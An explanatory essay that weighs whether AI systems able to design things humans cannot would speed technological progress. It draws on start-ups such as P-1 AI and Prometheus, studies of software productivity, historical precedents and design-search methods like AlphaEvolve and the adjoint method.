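# Whether AI that designs things humans cannot would change the pace of technological progress

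## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Engineers have used computers to design things since the 1960s. Computer-aided design (CAD) software lets them draw a part on a screen, and simulation software estimates how the part will bend, heat up or vibrate before anyone makes it. With these tools, a person still decides what the part should be. In the 2020s a number of start-ups began training AI systems to read a list of requirements, propose a design that meets them and check whether it would work. Most of what these companies offer would let engineering firms produce the same kinds of pumps and aircraft parts with fewer hours of work. Some engineers and founders think AI will matter most once it can design machines, materials and devices that people cannot. Whether AI can do this is a separate question from whether technology would then advance faster.

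### Eremenko's claim and Bezos's claim

The clearest statement of the claim comes from Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus and co-founder of the start-up P-1 AI. His company is building Archie, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) meant to work as a member of an engineering team. In *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, a 2025 episode of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, the hosts asked him how an ordinary person would notice if such a system succeeded. Eremenko answered that Archie would first make existing teams more productive, and people would see cheaper goods. The "really interesting stuff", he said, starts when Archie "can design things that we can't", such as starships, Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures around a star that collect its energy) and matrioshka brains (hypothetical giant computers that run on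 such energy).

P-1 AI described the same progression in its April 2025 launch announcement, from "dull and repetitive tasks" to things "we don't know how to build today". The second is much harder than the first. Goldman (2025), in *What if AI could design a jet engine—or even a starship?*, describes Archie's first job as that of a junior colleague who interprets requirements, drafts early concepts and checks designs against regulations.

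Eremenko talks about kinds of artefact, but does not say how often Archie would produce something new or how much faster any branch of engineering would move. He told Sequoia Capital that he was reluctant to forecast more than about three years ahead. His company's formal goal is also more modest than his mention of starships suggests. P-1 AI calls this goal "engineering AGI", after artificial general intelligence, and Eremenko defines it by two abilities. The first is reflection, the ability to examine one's own design process and see where it could have gone wrong, which he credits to the most senior human engineers. The second is competence in a product area without special training for it. A machine could have both abilities and never design anything that a good team of people could not.

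Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, runs the start-up Prometheus with Vik Bajaj, a former Google X executive, and in June 2026 they announced $12 billion of new funding. According to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, Bezos wants tools that make the "dream-build loop", the cycle from an idea to a product in volume manufacture, at least ten times faster. He says that getting the same jet engine with 10% more thrust from a manufacturer could take ten years. In an interview with CNBC (2026), he imagined the next generation of engine taking five years, or two, or one, and Bajaj spoke of generations that last months. Bezos told Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*, that a job for 100 engineers over ten years would become a job for ten engineers over one year. This would cut the time tenfold and the labour a hundredfold, from 1,000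 engineer-years to ten.

Bezos's goal doesn't require designs beyond human ability. Today's manufacturers can design the engine with 10% more thrust, and he wants them to have it sooner. When he first described the company's product in public, he called it "a very, very modern version" of CAD, as GeekWire (2026) reported. Yet if the tools did what he hopes, engines would improve faster. Eremenko's machine could produce a design beyond human ability without speeding up anything else.

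By November 2026, according to *估值 410 亿美元，贝佐斯打造「物理世界的 OpenAI」* (宇航猿, 2026), Bezos had told a conference in California that Prometheus's system designs analogue chips, radio equipment or valves in 12 hours, work that would take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. That is about 365 to 550 times faster in calendar time. The figure rests on Bezos's word, and the customer testing the tools on two projects is Blue Origin, his own rocket company. It also covers only design, whereas the loop he promised in June extends to volume manufacture.

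The idea of machines that out-design people is much older than either company. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay in which he imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". His argument leads to faster progress because each machine designs the next. Most artefacts, such as valves, don't design their successors, so for them the step from superior designs to faster progress needs a separate argument, which Good's essay does not supply.

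People still make broad versions of the claim. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI could soon become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang was warning about loss of control as much as promising progress. His sentence combines a claim about how capable AI will be with a claim about how fast those fields will advance, and each needs its own evidence.

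### What "beyond human" can mean

An *artefact* is a made thing with a function, such as an engine, a chip or an antenna. Here the term also covers drug molecules and algorithms. A *design* describes an artefact's parts, shapes and materials, and how they fit together, completely enough for somebody else to make it. A picture of a starship is therefore not a design, and neither is scientific knowledge alone. In HotNews.ro's *Jeff Bezos explică de ce AI-ul actual nu poate construi obiecte fizice*, Bezos illustrates the second point by saying that six of the greatest physicists in history, put in a room and asked to build a toaster, would have no idea how.

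People who call a machine's design "beyond human" may mean any of three things. The weakest is a *faster or cheaper design*, which matches human work but takes less time or money to produce. For example, kitchen-planning software can arrange the cupboards in a minute, much as a fitter would after an afternoon of measuring.

A *better design* beats the best known human design on a stated measure. Suppose a machine designs a shelf bracket that carries the same load as the best human-designed one but weighs a third less. A claim that the new bracket is better has to state the measure, because the bracket may also cost more to make or be harder to clean. An engineer may well understand at once why it works, and might have designed it herself with another month.

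An *unreachable design* is one that people could not have produced with any realistic effort. Whether a design is unreachable depends on what tools those people have. A phone's processor, for example, has billions of transistors, and no team could work out by hand where to put them all so that every signal arrives on time. But chip companies routinely produce such layouts with software that was in use long before the present wave of AI. For a claim about new AI systems, the fair comparison is with engineers using existing software, and by that standard the processor's layout is not unreachable.

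Public evidence from Prometheus so far fits the weakest sense of the claim. 宇航猿 describes a trial in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in one sentence, to design such a craft again. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors turning in opposite directions on one axis. It chose the two-rotor layout, which is close to the craft NASA flew, and worked out details such as the width of the blades for the thin Martian air. If the account is accurate, that is quick and useful work. Such a close match with the human design suggests that the system can reach a design with less effort, but it is not evidence that the system can produce a better one. NASA's helicopter is also famous, so the system's training data may have helped.

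Designs within human reach can matter too. Many things have never been made because nobody could justify the cost of working them out. Bezos told CNBC that 99.9% of the ideas people have over dinner never leave their heads, because they are too hard to carry through. Hoffman argues that cheaper tinkering means more tinkering, and that some of it will yield goods as new as the bicycle was in the 1890s and the desktop computer a century later. People could design such goods without AI but have not done so. Eremenko's distinction between efficiency and the interesting part is therefore less sharp than it sounds. A large enough fall in the cost of design could produce new kinds of product even if no single design were beyond a human engineer. Hoffman offers this as a view, though, and concedes that Prometheus has given few specifics to support it.

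### One better design and a faster pace

The *level* of a technology is how good it is now on some measure, such as fuel burned per passenger or computation per dollar. Its *pace of progress* is the rate at which that measure improves. A better design raises the level but may not change the pace.

Take a field that improves by 10% a year, and let a machine produce one design that is 50% better than the best available. The field would have got there by itself in the number of years it takes for 10% annual growth to add up to 50%:

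years gained = ln(1.5) / ln(1.1) ≈ 4.3

The design puts the field about 4.3 years ahead of its former schedule, and then progress resumes at the old rate. Ten years later, products are still 50% better than they would have been, but the lead is still 4.3 years. The time saved by the same design depends heavily on the field. It is more than 20 years where progress runs at 2% a year, and about 14 months where progress runs at 40% a year. An impressive percentage is therefore a poor guide to how far a design has advanced its field unless we also know how fast the field was already progressing.

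The pace changes only if such designs keep arriving. The table shows how the same field would progress if, in addition to its usual improvement of 10% a year, new designs arrived at different intervals, each 50% better than the last.

| A design 50% better arrives | Average improvement per year | Time for performance to double |
|---|---|---|
| Once only | 10%, after the jump | 7.3 years |
| Every 10 years | 14.6% | 5.1 years |
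| Every 4.3 years | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Every year | 65% | 1.4 years |

One such design every 4.3 years doubles the field's pace, so that each year brings two years of progress at the old rate. One every decade still speeds the field up considerably, but people outside it might never notice.

The arithmetic counts the machine's designs as additions to what engineers would have done anyway. If engineers would have reached the same improvements a few years later, progress slows after the initial jump and the true gain is smaller. The arithmetic can also understate the gain, because some inventions open new lines of work. Bezos's example to CNBC is the solar cell, which "continued to get better and better" after somebody invented it. One such design can raise the pace of progress for decades, though the improvement still comes from the many later designs it makes possible.

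The same arithmetic applies to Bezos's jet engine. A manufacturer whose development programmes each take ten years and add 10% more thrust improves its engines by just under 1% a year. If each programme took one year, the rate would be 10%, even if human engineers knew how to design every engine along the way. This holds only if the next 10% can always be found and does not become harder to get, which shorter programmes do not by themselves guarantee.

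### The links between a superior design and faster progress

Put together, the argument that AI design would change the pace of technological progress depends on five things being true.

1. The machine finds a design superior to the best that people have.
2. The design works when somebody builds it, and not only in the simulation that scored it.
3. Somebody makes it in quantity, and customers adopt it.
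4. Such designs come often enough to speed up a field.
5. Enough fields speed up to matter for technology or the economy overall.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. Suppose a machine produced a flawless design for a Dyson sphere, one of Eremenko's grandest examples. The design would be unreachable for human designers by any standard, but no industry on Earth could build it. A jet engine is far easier to make, yet Bajaj told CNBC that engineers usually spend years building prototypes to prove that a finished design works, and that manufacturing then involves many hundreds of thousands of processes.

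Bezos's version of the claim doesn't require a superior design, since a cheaper one will do, but it does require every step that follows design. A loop that ends in volume manufacture includes proving the product and making it, so an AI system that shortened only the design work would miss the tenfold target if the other steps took more than a tenth of the original time. To support the overall effect, Bezos points out that somebody invented the plough, somebody later invented the steam engine, and each time "we all got wealthier". That is a fair argument that inventions matter, but it does not show that slow design has limited their number.

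The final step also requires more than a few dramatic cases. Suppose a field that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its pace of improvement from 10% a year to 20%. If the whole improvement counts as extra output, the economy's annual growth rises by roughly 2% of ten percentage points, or 0.2 points. Ten such fields would have to do the same to add two points. A change in the overall pace therefore requires either the breadth that Wang describes or faster progress in something used to make nearly every other product, such as chips.

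## What AI tools do for existing engineering organisations

Most engineers at industrial companies spend little time inventing machines. Eremenko told Sequoia Capital that most of them do "semi customization", which means adapting an existing product for one customer. Airbus, his former employer, seldom designs an aircraft from scratch. Its engineers work far more often on derivatives of existing aircraft or on versions for particular airlines, each with its own cabin layout, entertainment system and cockpit requirements. Makers of data-centre cooling systems call such jobs "specials". Each must suit a particular building, meet the customer's requirements and comply with building codes, and specials take up most of these companies' engineering hours.

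P-1 AI chose specials for Archie's first deployment. Eremenko says he wants to sell "work, not software", because a manufacturer spends much more on engineers than on their tools. A company like Airbus also already has hundreds or even thousands of engineering programs, and adding another is very hard. So Archie appears on Slack or Teams like a remote colleague, takes instructions in ordinary language and runs the same simulation programs as the human engineers, and the customer doesn't have to change its processes. Senior engineers check Archie's work as they would any junior's, and Eremenko expects these existing reviews and tests to catch its mistakes, as long as it makes no more than people do.

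He aims for Archies to make up 10% of the engineering workforce in the next few years. If a team of nine engineers gets one Archie that works as fast as one of them, the team completes about 11% more specials. If Archie works five times as fast, the team completes about 56% more, as long as the nine people can check everything. In both cases the customer gets the same kind of chiller as before, only sooner or at a lower price, so the design is "beyond human" only in the weakest sense, that of being cheaper.

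Reducing the engineering hours each design takes can still matter a good deal. According to Eremenko, cooling systems are now among the items that delay data centre construction, and a shortage of engineering hours limits how many the manufacturers can deliver. If he is right, producing more custom chillers would mean more data centres each year, even if every chiller were of a familiar type.

### What P-1 AI reports about Archie

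In July 2026 P-1 AI (2026) announced a $50 million funding round and said that Archie was "at the level of a junior mechanical and electrical engineer". The company says it has design partnerships with several leading manufacturers of data centre cooling and power equipment, and that Archie has completed whole engineering workflows in "a fraction of the time" that people need. Its first partnerships in the car and aerospace industries were due to begin later that year.

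These are the company's own claims. P-1 AI names no customer and does not say how large "a fraction" is. A design partnership does not show that anybody relies on Archie for routine orders. In 2025 Eremenko described two measurements that would help show how good Archie is. The first was a test called Archie IQ, which the company planned to give to Archie and to entry-level, average and expert human engineers. The second was Archie's error rate in a customer pilot, which he expected to measure later that year. The July 2026 announcement includes neither a test score nor an error rate.

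In Machine Design's *Engineering Bandwidth and the Next Industrial Renaissance*, Silvio Memme, P-1 AI's head of business development, describes a chiller manufacturer where six engineers spend nearly two years on dozens of variants of one product line. They often fully model variants that the company never builds. Memme writes that an AI agent lets the team decide earlier which variants deserve the effort and cuts the time to design and validate them from months to weeks. He calls these results measurable but gives no measurements and doesn't name the manufacturer. No independent measurement of Archie's work has turned up.

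Memme also cites an estimate that engineers spend 40% to 60% of their time on repetitive work, such as updating models, setting up simulations and maintaining parts lists. If an AI took over all of this work and nobody had to check the results, the same engineers could do 1.7 to 2.5 times as much. That would be a large gain, but far less than the "10x engineer" that P-1 AI advertises, which would require the AI to take over 90% of an engineer's work.

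### Measured gains in software

The nearest good measurements come from software, where developers have used AI tools for several years and record every change in detail. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers randomly chosen to receive an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%.

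AI tools have since become much more capable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies three generations of them: code completion, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that complete tasks on their own. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, it compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, at successive stages of production.

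| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. AI output is a poor substitute for this work, so in their model even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a limited amount.

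Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they examined, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or users have not found them yet, and the researchers cannot tell which.

The developers in this study chose when to adopt the tools, which could bias the results. A developer about to start a large project may well adopt an AI agent that same week, and the agent's estimated effect would then include work the developer was going to do anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. The difference between stages is probably more reliable than the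 size of the effect at any one stage, since the same developers produced both the commits and the releases.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

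AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, controlling for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience. That is plausible, but the size of the gain remains quite uncertain.

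The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but nobody measured how useful the additional code was. The company is an unusually favourable case, according to He and colleagues, because it placed no limits on AI use and encouraged staff to experiment.

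A gain in output may also fail to show up in a company's earnings. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in many industries. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI. The 37% share was about the same as in 2025, even though more of the organisations were using AI on a large scale. These figures are respondents' opinions, and people may overrate their own productivity or not know how AI has affected earnings.

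### What carries over to hardware

Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software, where generative AI has advanced furthest. But engineers in other fields also need to check AI's work. Grosser (2025) spent a year interviewing engineers, founders and executives about AI, and concludes in *The Intelligent Workflow* that "as generation becomes cheap, selection becomes expensive". Engineers have to decide which of many candidate designs to trust, and mistakes cost them more than they cost programmers. A programmer can usually reverse a bad change in minutes, but a manufacturer that discovers a mistake after cutting the metal has to pay for the metal again. The software company let AI systems take over much of its reviewing, but a maker of aircraft or chillers would have good reason to do so more slowly.

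He and colleagues also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in software projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. Specials are modifications to established products, so they resemble the older projects more than the newer ones. If the age of the code explains the difference, average gains in software overstate Archie's prospects. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

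Hardware has an advantage over apps, which may never find a user, because a special has a buyer before anyone starts to design it. If engineering hours are what holds up deliveries, as Eremenko says, customers should benefit more from the time saved than they do with apps. But if the factory or its suppliers are already at full capacity, finished designs will wait in a queue. The software studies cannot show which case is more common.

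Manufacturers have little experience of their own with AI agents so far. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 10% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations were using AI agents on a large scale in software engineering, compared with 3% in manufacturing.

### The disavowed study of a materials laboratory

For about six months, a study of industrial research seemed to provide what the software evidence lacks. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a paper about the research laboratory of a large American company. He wrote that the laboratory had given an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. He reported that scientists with the tool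 discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. He also wrote that the new materials had more novel chemical structures and led to more radical inventions, and that the output of the best researchers nearly doubled while the bottom third gained little.

If true, these results would have been very important for the argument that AI design speeds up technology, because they came from physical products, rested on a randomised comparison, and covered novelty as well as quantity. Economists and AI researchers discussed the paper widely before any journal had accepted it.

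MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, had told the university they were concerned about its validity, and MIT began a confidential review in February. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the website that hosted it and from *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Student privacy law kept MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings, and that they were speaking out because it was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science.

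The reported gains fall from 44% for materials to 17% for products, much as the gains in software shrink between code and releases. If the data are unreliable, this resemblance does not confirm the pattern seen in software. The disavowal does not show that AI is useless in a materials laboratory either, so how much it helps there is as uncertain as it was before November 2024.

*Superhuman science*, a Brookings working paper, models research as a search through a vast number of possible products, with several rounds of testing. In the model, better predictions from AI raise the expected value of what the search finds, but they can raise or lower the demand for later testing, depending on the type of product. A better tool therefore doesn't always save laboratory work, though this result is theoretical. Grosser reports that a company called Aionics found a battery electrolyte for General Motors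 by computer, and that chemists then made and tested it, all in under three months. He says it works at −90°C, whereas the industry's best had stopped at −20°C. Even if every detail is right, one project cannot show how often such searches succeed, or how long the same chemists would have needed without AI.

### Electric motors and computer-aided design as precedents

Small effects in the early years do not rule out large ones later. The best-known argument for this is in the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which studied the electrification of American factories. A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand along the shafts, and they all stopped when the engine or wheel did.

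The first factory owners to adopt electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained only a little. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work moved, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Around 1900, almost 20 years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

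As P-1 AI sells it, Archie resembles the large motor attached to the old shafts. Eremenko presents it as an advantage that customers don't have to change how they work, and that surely helps make the first sale. But if David's history is any guide, companies that change nothing else will get the smaller part of the gain. David and colleagues note similar findings from research on an intermediate case, the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s. Those investments raised productivity only where companies also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

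McKinsey's survey offers weak evidence of the same pattern. Tinkoff and colleagues singled out the 6% of respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The group has only 92 members, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign. It is also possible that companies already doing well with AI could better afford to reorganise.

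Computer-aided design (CAD) is a closer but less encouraging precedent. Before the 1980s, Grosser writes, it took several specialists to produce one validated design by hand. CAD and simulation software eventually let a single engineer draw, simulate, revise and document it. Yet he describes the productivity gains as "incremental rather than transformative", because companies still designed, simulated, tested and manufactured in sequence. He thinks AI will break up this sequence, with one engineer supervising many agents that design, simulate and check at the same time. Grosser draws mainly on interviews, and the national productivity statistics he mentions reflect much besides design software, so his account of CAD is informed judgement rather than measurement. If it is right, engineers had powerful new tools for about forty years without a major reorganisation of their work, and AI will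 not necessarily bring one either.

These precedents support part of Eremenko's claim that the interesting part begins when AI can design things people cannot. They show that a technology's first uses can be a poor guide to its eventual effect, but they don't support his explanation of where the large effect would come from. With the electric motor, a large gain in productivity followed after people worked out new factory layouts, none of which were beyond human ability. Such a gain therefore doesn't require superhuman design. We can't tell from the history of motors whether superhuman design would add a further gain, because motors couldn't design anything.

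Reorganising an engineering department might even change the pace of progress, because the department produces each new design, whereas rebuilding a factory raises output per worker only once. If a chiller manufacturer reorganised around AI agents and released new generations twice as often, its chillers could improve faster for the same reason as Bezos's jet engines, even if humans could have designed every one of them.

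## How a machine produces a design

Simulation software calculates how a given design will perform. Designing runs the other way, from the desired performance to an object that delivers it. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a paper from P-1 AI, gives two reasons why designing is harder: many different designs can meet the same requirements, and most tools can only evaluate designs, not produce them. So a machine usually has to propose a design, check it and try again.

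A puzzle described by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, shows the procedure in its simplest form. Take 50 points and join as many pairs as possible with lines, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A program can attack the puzzle in five steps:

1. Represent the design. A list of the joined pairs describes any possible answer.
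2. Propose a candidate by adding or removing a line.
3. Score the candidate. The program counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden shape.
4. Keep the candidate if its score is higher, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat until no single change helps.

The *evaluator* is whatever does the scoring, which may be a formula, a simulation, a laboratory test or a person. A search for a better antenna follows the same steps, but with a more complicated representation and a much slower evaluator.

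How a program represents a design determines which designs its search can reach. A program that describes a wing by its length, width and thickness will never produce a design with two wings, however long it runs. A program that divides space into tiny blocks, each solid or empty, can describe almost any shape, but nearly all of those shapes are useless.

The evaluator also has to reward near misses. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful. A count of touching cylinders would have given two that almost touch no better score than two far apart.

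### Evolution, gradients and generative models

Design systems differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. *Evolutionary search* keeps a population of designs, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and drops the worst. It needs only a score from the evaluator, so it works even when nobody can write down an equation linking the design to its performance. It is wasteful because most random changes to a working design make it worse. The population can also fill up with near-copies of one early success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies such a search to encryption software, mentions two remedies. One is to let several populations develop separately, and the other is to keep the best candidate of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one, even if one type scores higher.

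When the score changes smoothly with the design, a machine can calculate how to change the design to improve the score. The *gradient* lists how much the score would change if each parameter of the design changed slightly. The obvious way to calculate it is the method of finite differences, which changes one parameter at a time and reruns the simulation after each change. With P parameters, this takes P + 1 simulations, including one of the unchanged design (*Inverse Design of Multi-input Multi-output 2D Metastructured Devices*, 2021). A device with 10,000 parameters would need 10,001 simulations to calculate the gradient once.

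The *adjoint method* needs only two simulations, however many parameters there are. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (Schul, Mason and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for photonic devices, which steer light on a chip. The first simulation sends light into the device as usual. The second, the adjoint simulation, sends it backwards from the desired output. Together, the two resulting fields show how much changing the material at each point would affect the score.

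In mathematical terms, the simulation solves the equation A u = b, where b is a fixed source of light, u is the resulting field, and A depends on the design parameters p. If J is the score, the adjoint simulation finds a second field, v, and the gradient follows from both:

Aᵀ v = ∂J/∂u

∂J/∂pᵢ = −vᵀ (∂A/∂pᵢ) u

Only u and v take much computation, and the same pair works for every parameter. Schul and colleagues write that a search typically takes several hundred steps. With 300 steps and one minute per simulation, the adjoint method would take ten hours, while finite differences would take nearly six years for a device with 10,000 parameters.

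A photonic device two micrometres across, made of 20-nanometre blocks that are each solid or empty, has 2^1,000,000 possible forms, too many for any search to try. Following the gradient leads to a good design after trying at most a few hundred of them. But that design is a local optimum, which no small change can improve, and a much better one may exist. Gradients also don't apply directly to yes-or-no choices, such as whether a block is solid. Engineers often get round this by first letting each block be partly solid, then making every block fully solid or empty and optimising again.

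The method also requires access to the equations inside the simulator. *Merging automatic differentiation and the adjoint method for photonic inverse design* (2023) calls it impractical when those equations depend on the parameters in a complicated way, or when the score requires long calculations after the simulation. Still, engineers have used it for decades to shape mechanical parts, according to *Inverse design in photonics by topology optimization* (2020). It is therefore one of the existing tools that a new AI system has to outperform.

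*Generative models* take another approach, which suits proteins and materials. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has about 10^130 possible sequences. Very few of them fold into anything useful. A generative model learns from known examples what working proteins look like and then produces similar new ones, so less time is wasted on hopeless sequences.

To get a protein with a particular property, the designer has to steer the model. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of methods that learn from a fixed set of past results, describes two ways of doing this. One is to train the model to produce designs directly from the desired property. The other is to train one model on what designs look like and a second to predict the property of a given design, and let the second guide the first. Bayes' rule connects the two:

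p(design | property) ∝ p(property | design) × p(design)

Both methods need many examples, at least some of them with measured properties. Biologists can draw on a vast number of working proteins found in nature, but nobody has a comparable collection of jet engines.

### Language models that write and revise designs

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, but a large language model trained on a great deal of existing code can propose changes that at least make sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to alter programs in an evolutionary search. Each program may be the design being sought, such as a scheduling algorithm, or a set of instructions for finding or building that design (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

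The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple program that already works, and an evaluation function. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and sends them to a language model along with their scores. The model replies with edits to particular lines. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and promising programs go into the database for later rounds. To save computing time, users can have the evaluator run easy tests first and harder ones only on programs that pass.

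Better guesses matter most when each check takes a lot of computing. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of proposals from a language model, so each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. A run of 5,000 candidates at 100 hours each would still take 500,000 hours of computing, which Google can arrange more easily than most engineering firms can.

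When answers can be checked quickly, the language model is the slow part of the search. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, solved this by having it evolve programs that run their own searches. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and can test millions of possibilities before the language model has to write anything else.

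The mathematicians also found that AlphaEvolve nearly always did better with an expert's advice in the prompt. In one problem, it fell well short of the best known construction until they told it what size was possible. It then immediately produced much better constructions, and eventually matched the known result. Nobody would be able to give that kind of hint for a design that people could not have produced.

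Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They were judging the language models of 2025, and they observed that more capable models made better suggestions. On one simple problem, though, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total.

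Newer systems leave more of the search to the model. *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that in AlphaEvolve and similar systems, people fix the search loop in advance and the language model only proposes candidates. The paper's system instead lets a coding agent write its own tools and run experiments before it submits a candidate. It also periodically clears the agent's working text, which keeps costs down and helps the agent find new ideas.

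Agents can work on hardware in a similar way by operating engineering software. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the start-up Architect Labs says its agents designed a processor named Frostbite, which so far exists only in simulation. The agents read research papers, built simple models of the options in Python, chose one concept and wrote a 141-page plan in English. After they produced a first detailed description of the circuits, the company discarded the plan because many of its estimates were "well off what was physically possible". The agents then wrote the specification in a formal language that the company can translate for a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a logical argument. A language model can evidently write a long, detailed plan for an impossible chip, and only checks outside the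 model will catch the error.

### P-1 AI's system for whole products

A chiller or an aircraft is harder to design this way than a photonic device, because its parts interact through heat, electricity, vibration and fluid flow at once. P-1 AI wants Archie to handle such products, but the company's main difficulty is a lack of examples. Eremenko told Sequoia Capital that a model should ideally learn from millions of aircraft designs to predict what would happen if an Airbus A320's wing area grew by 10%. Perhaps a thousand designs have existed since aviation began. Manufacturers keep most of the data to themselves, and the designs aren't recorded in a common format.

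P-1 AI invents designs to train its AI model. Its staff build a catalogue of component models, such as fans, compressors and heat exchangers, along with rules for how components can fit together. Software assembles the components into hypothetical products and simulates each one. Each product's description and simulated performance form one training example. Most of the examples are close to designs that manufacturers use. A smaller number are very different designs that no sensible engineer would choose, included so that the AI model can learn why the usual designs are better.

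The work grows quickly with the number of different parts in the product. Eremenko said the catalogue must be about a hundred times larger than a typical design, or more. A data-centre cooling system has roughly 1,000 different parts, so it would need a catalogue of about 100,000. An aircraft has about a million and would need 100 million to a billion. In 2025 the company was still building its catalogue by hand and developing tools to automate this. It planned to move to products ten times more complex each year, but Eremenko said the computing needed for a million-part system was not yet within reach.

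A language model, the orchestrator, breaks an engineer's request into basic operations: evaluating a design, producing one from requirements, and finding errors or filling gaps. Other programs carry these out. One handles geometry, such as whether two parts would collide. Another is a language model that P-1 AI has retrained to work with code-like descriptions of physical systems, and that is no longer much good at English.

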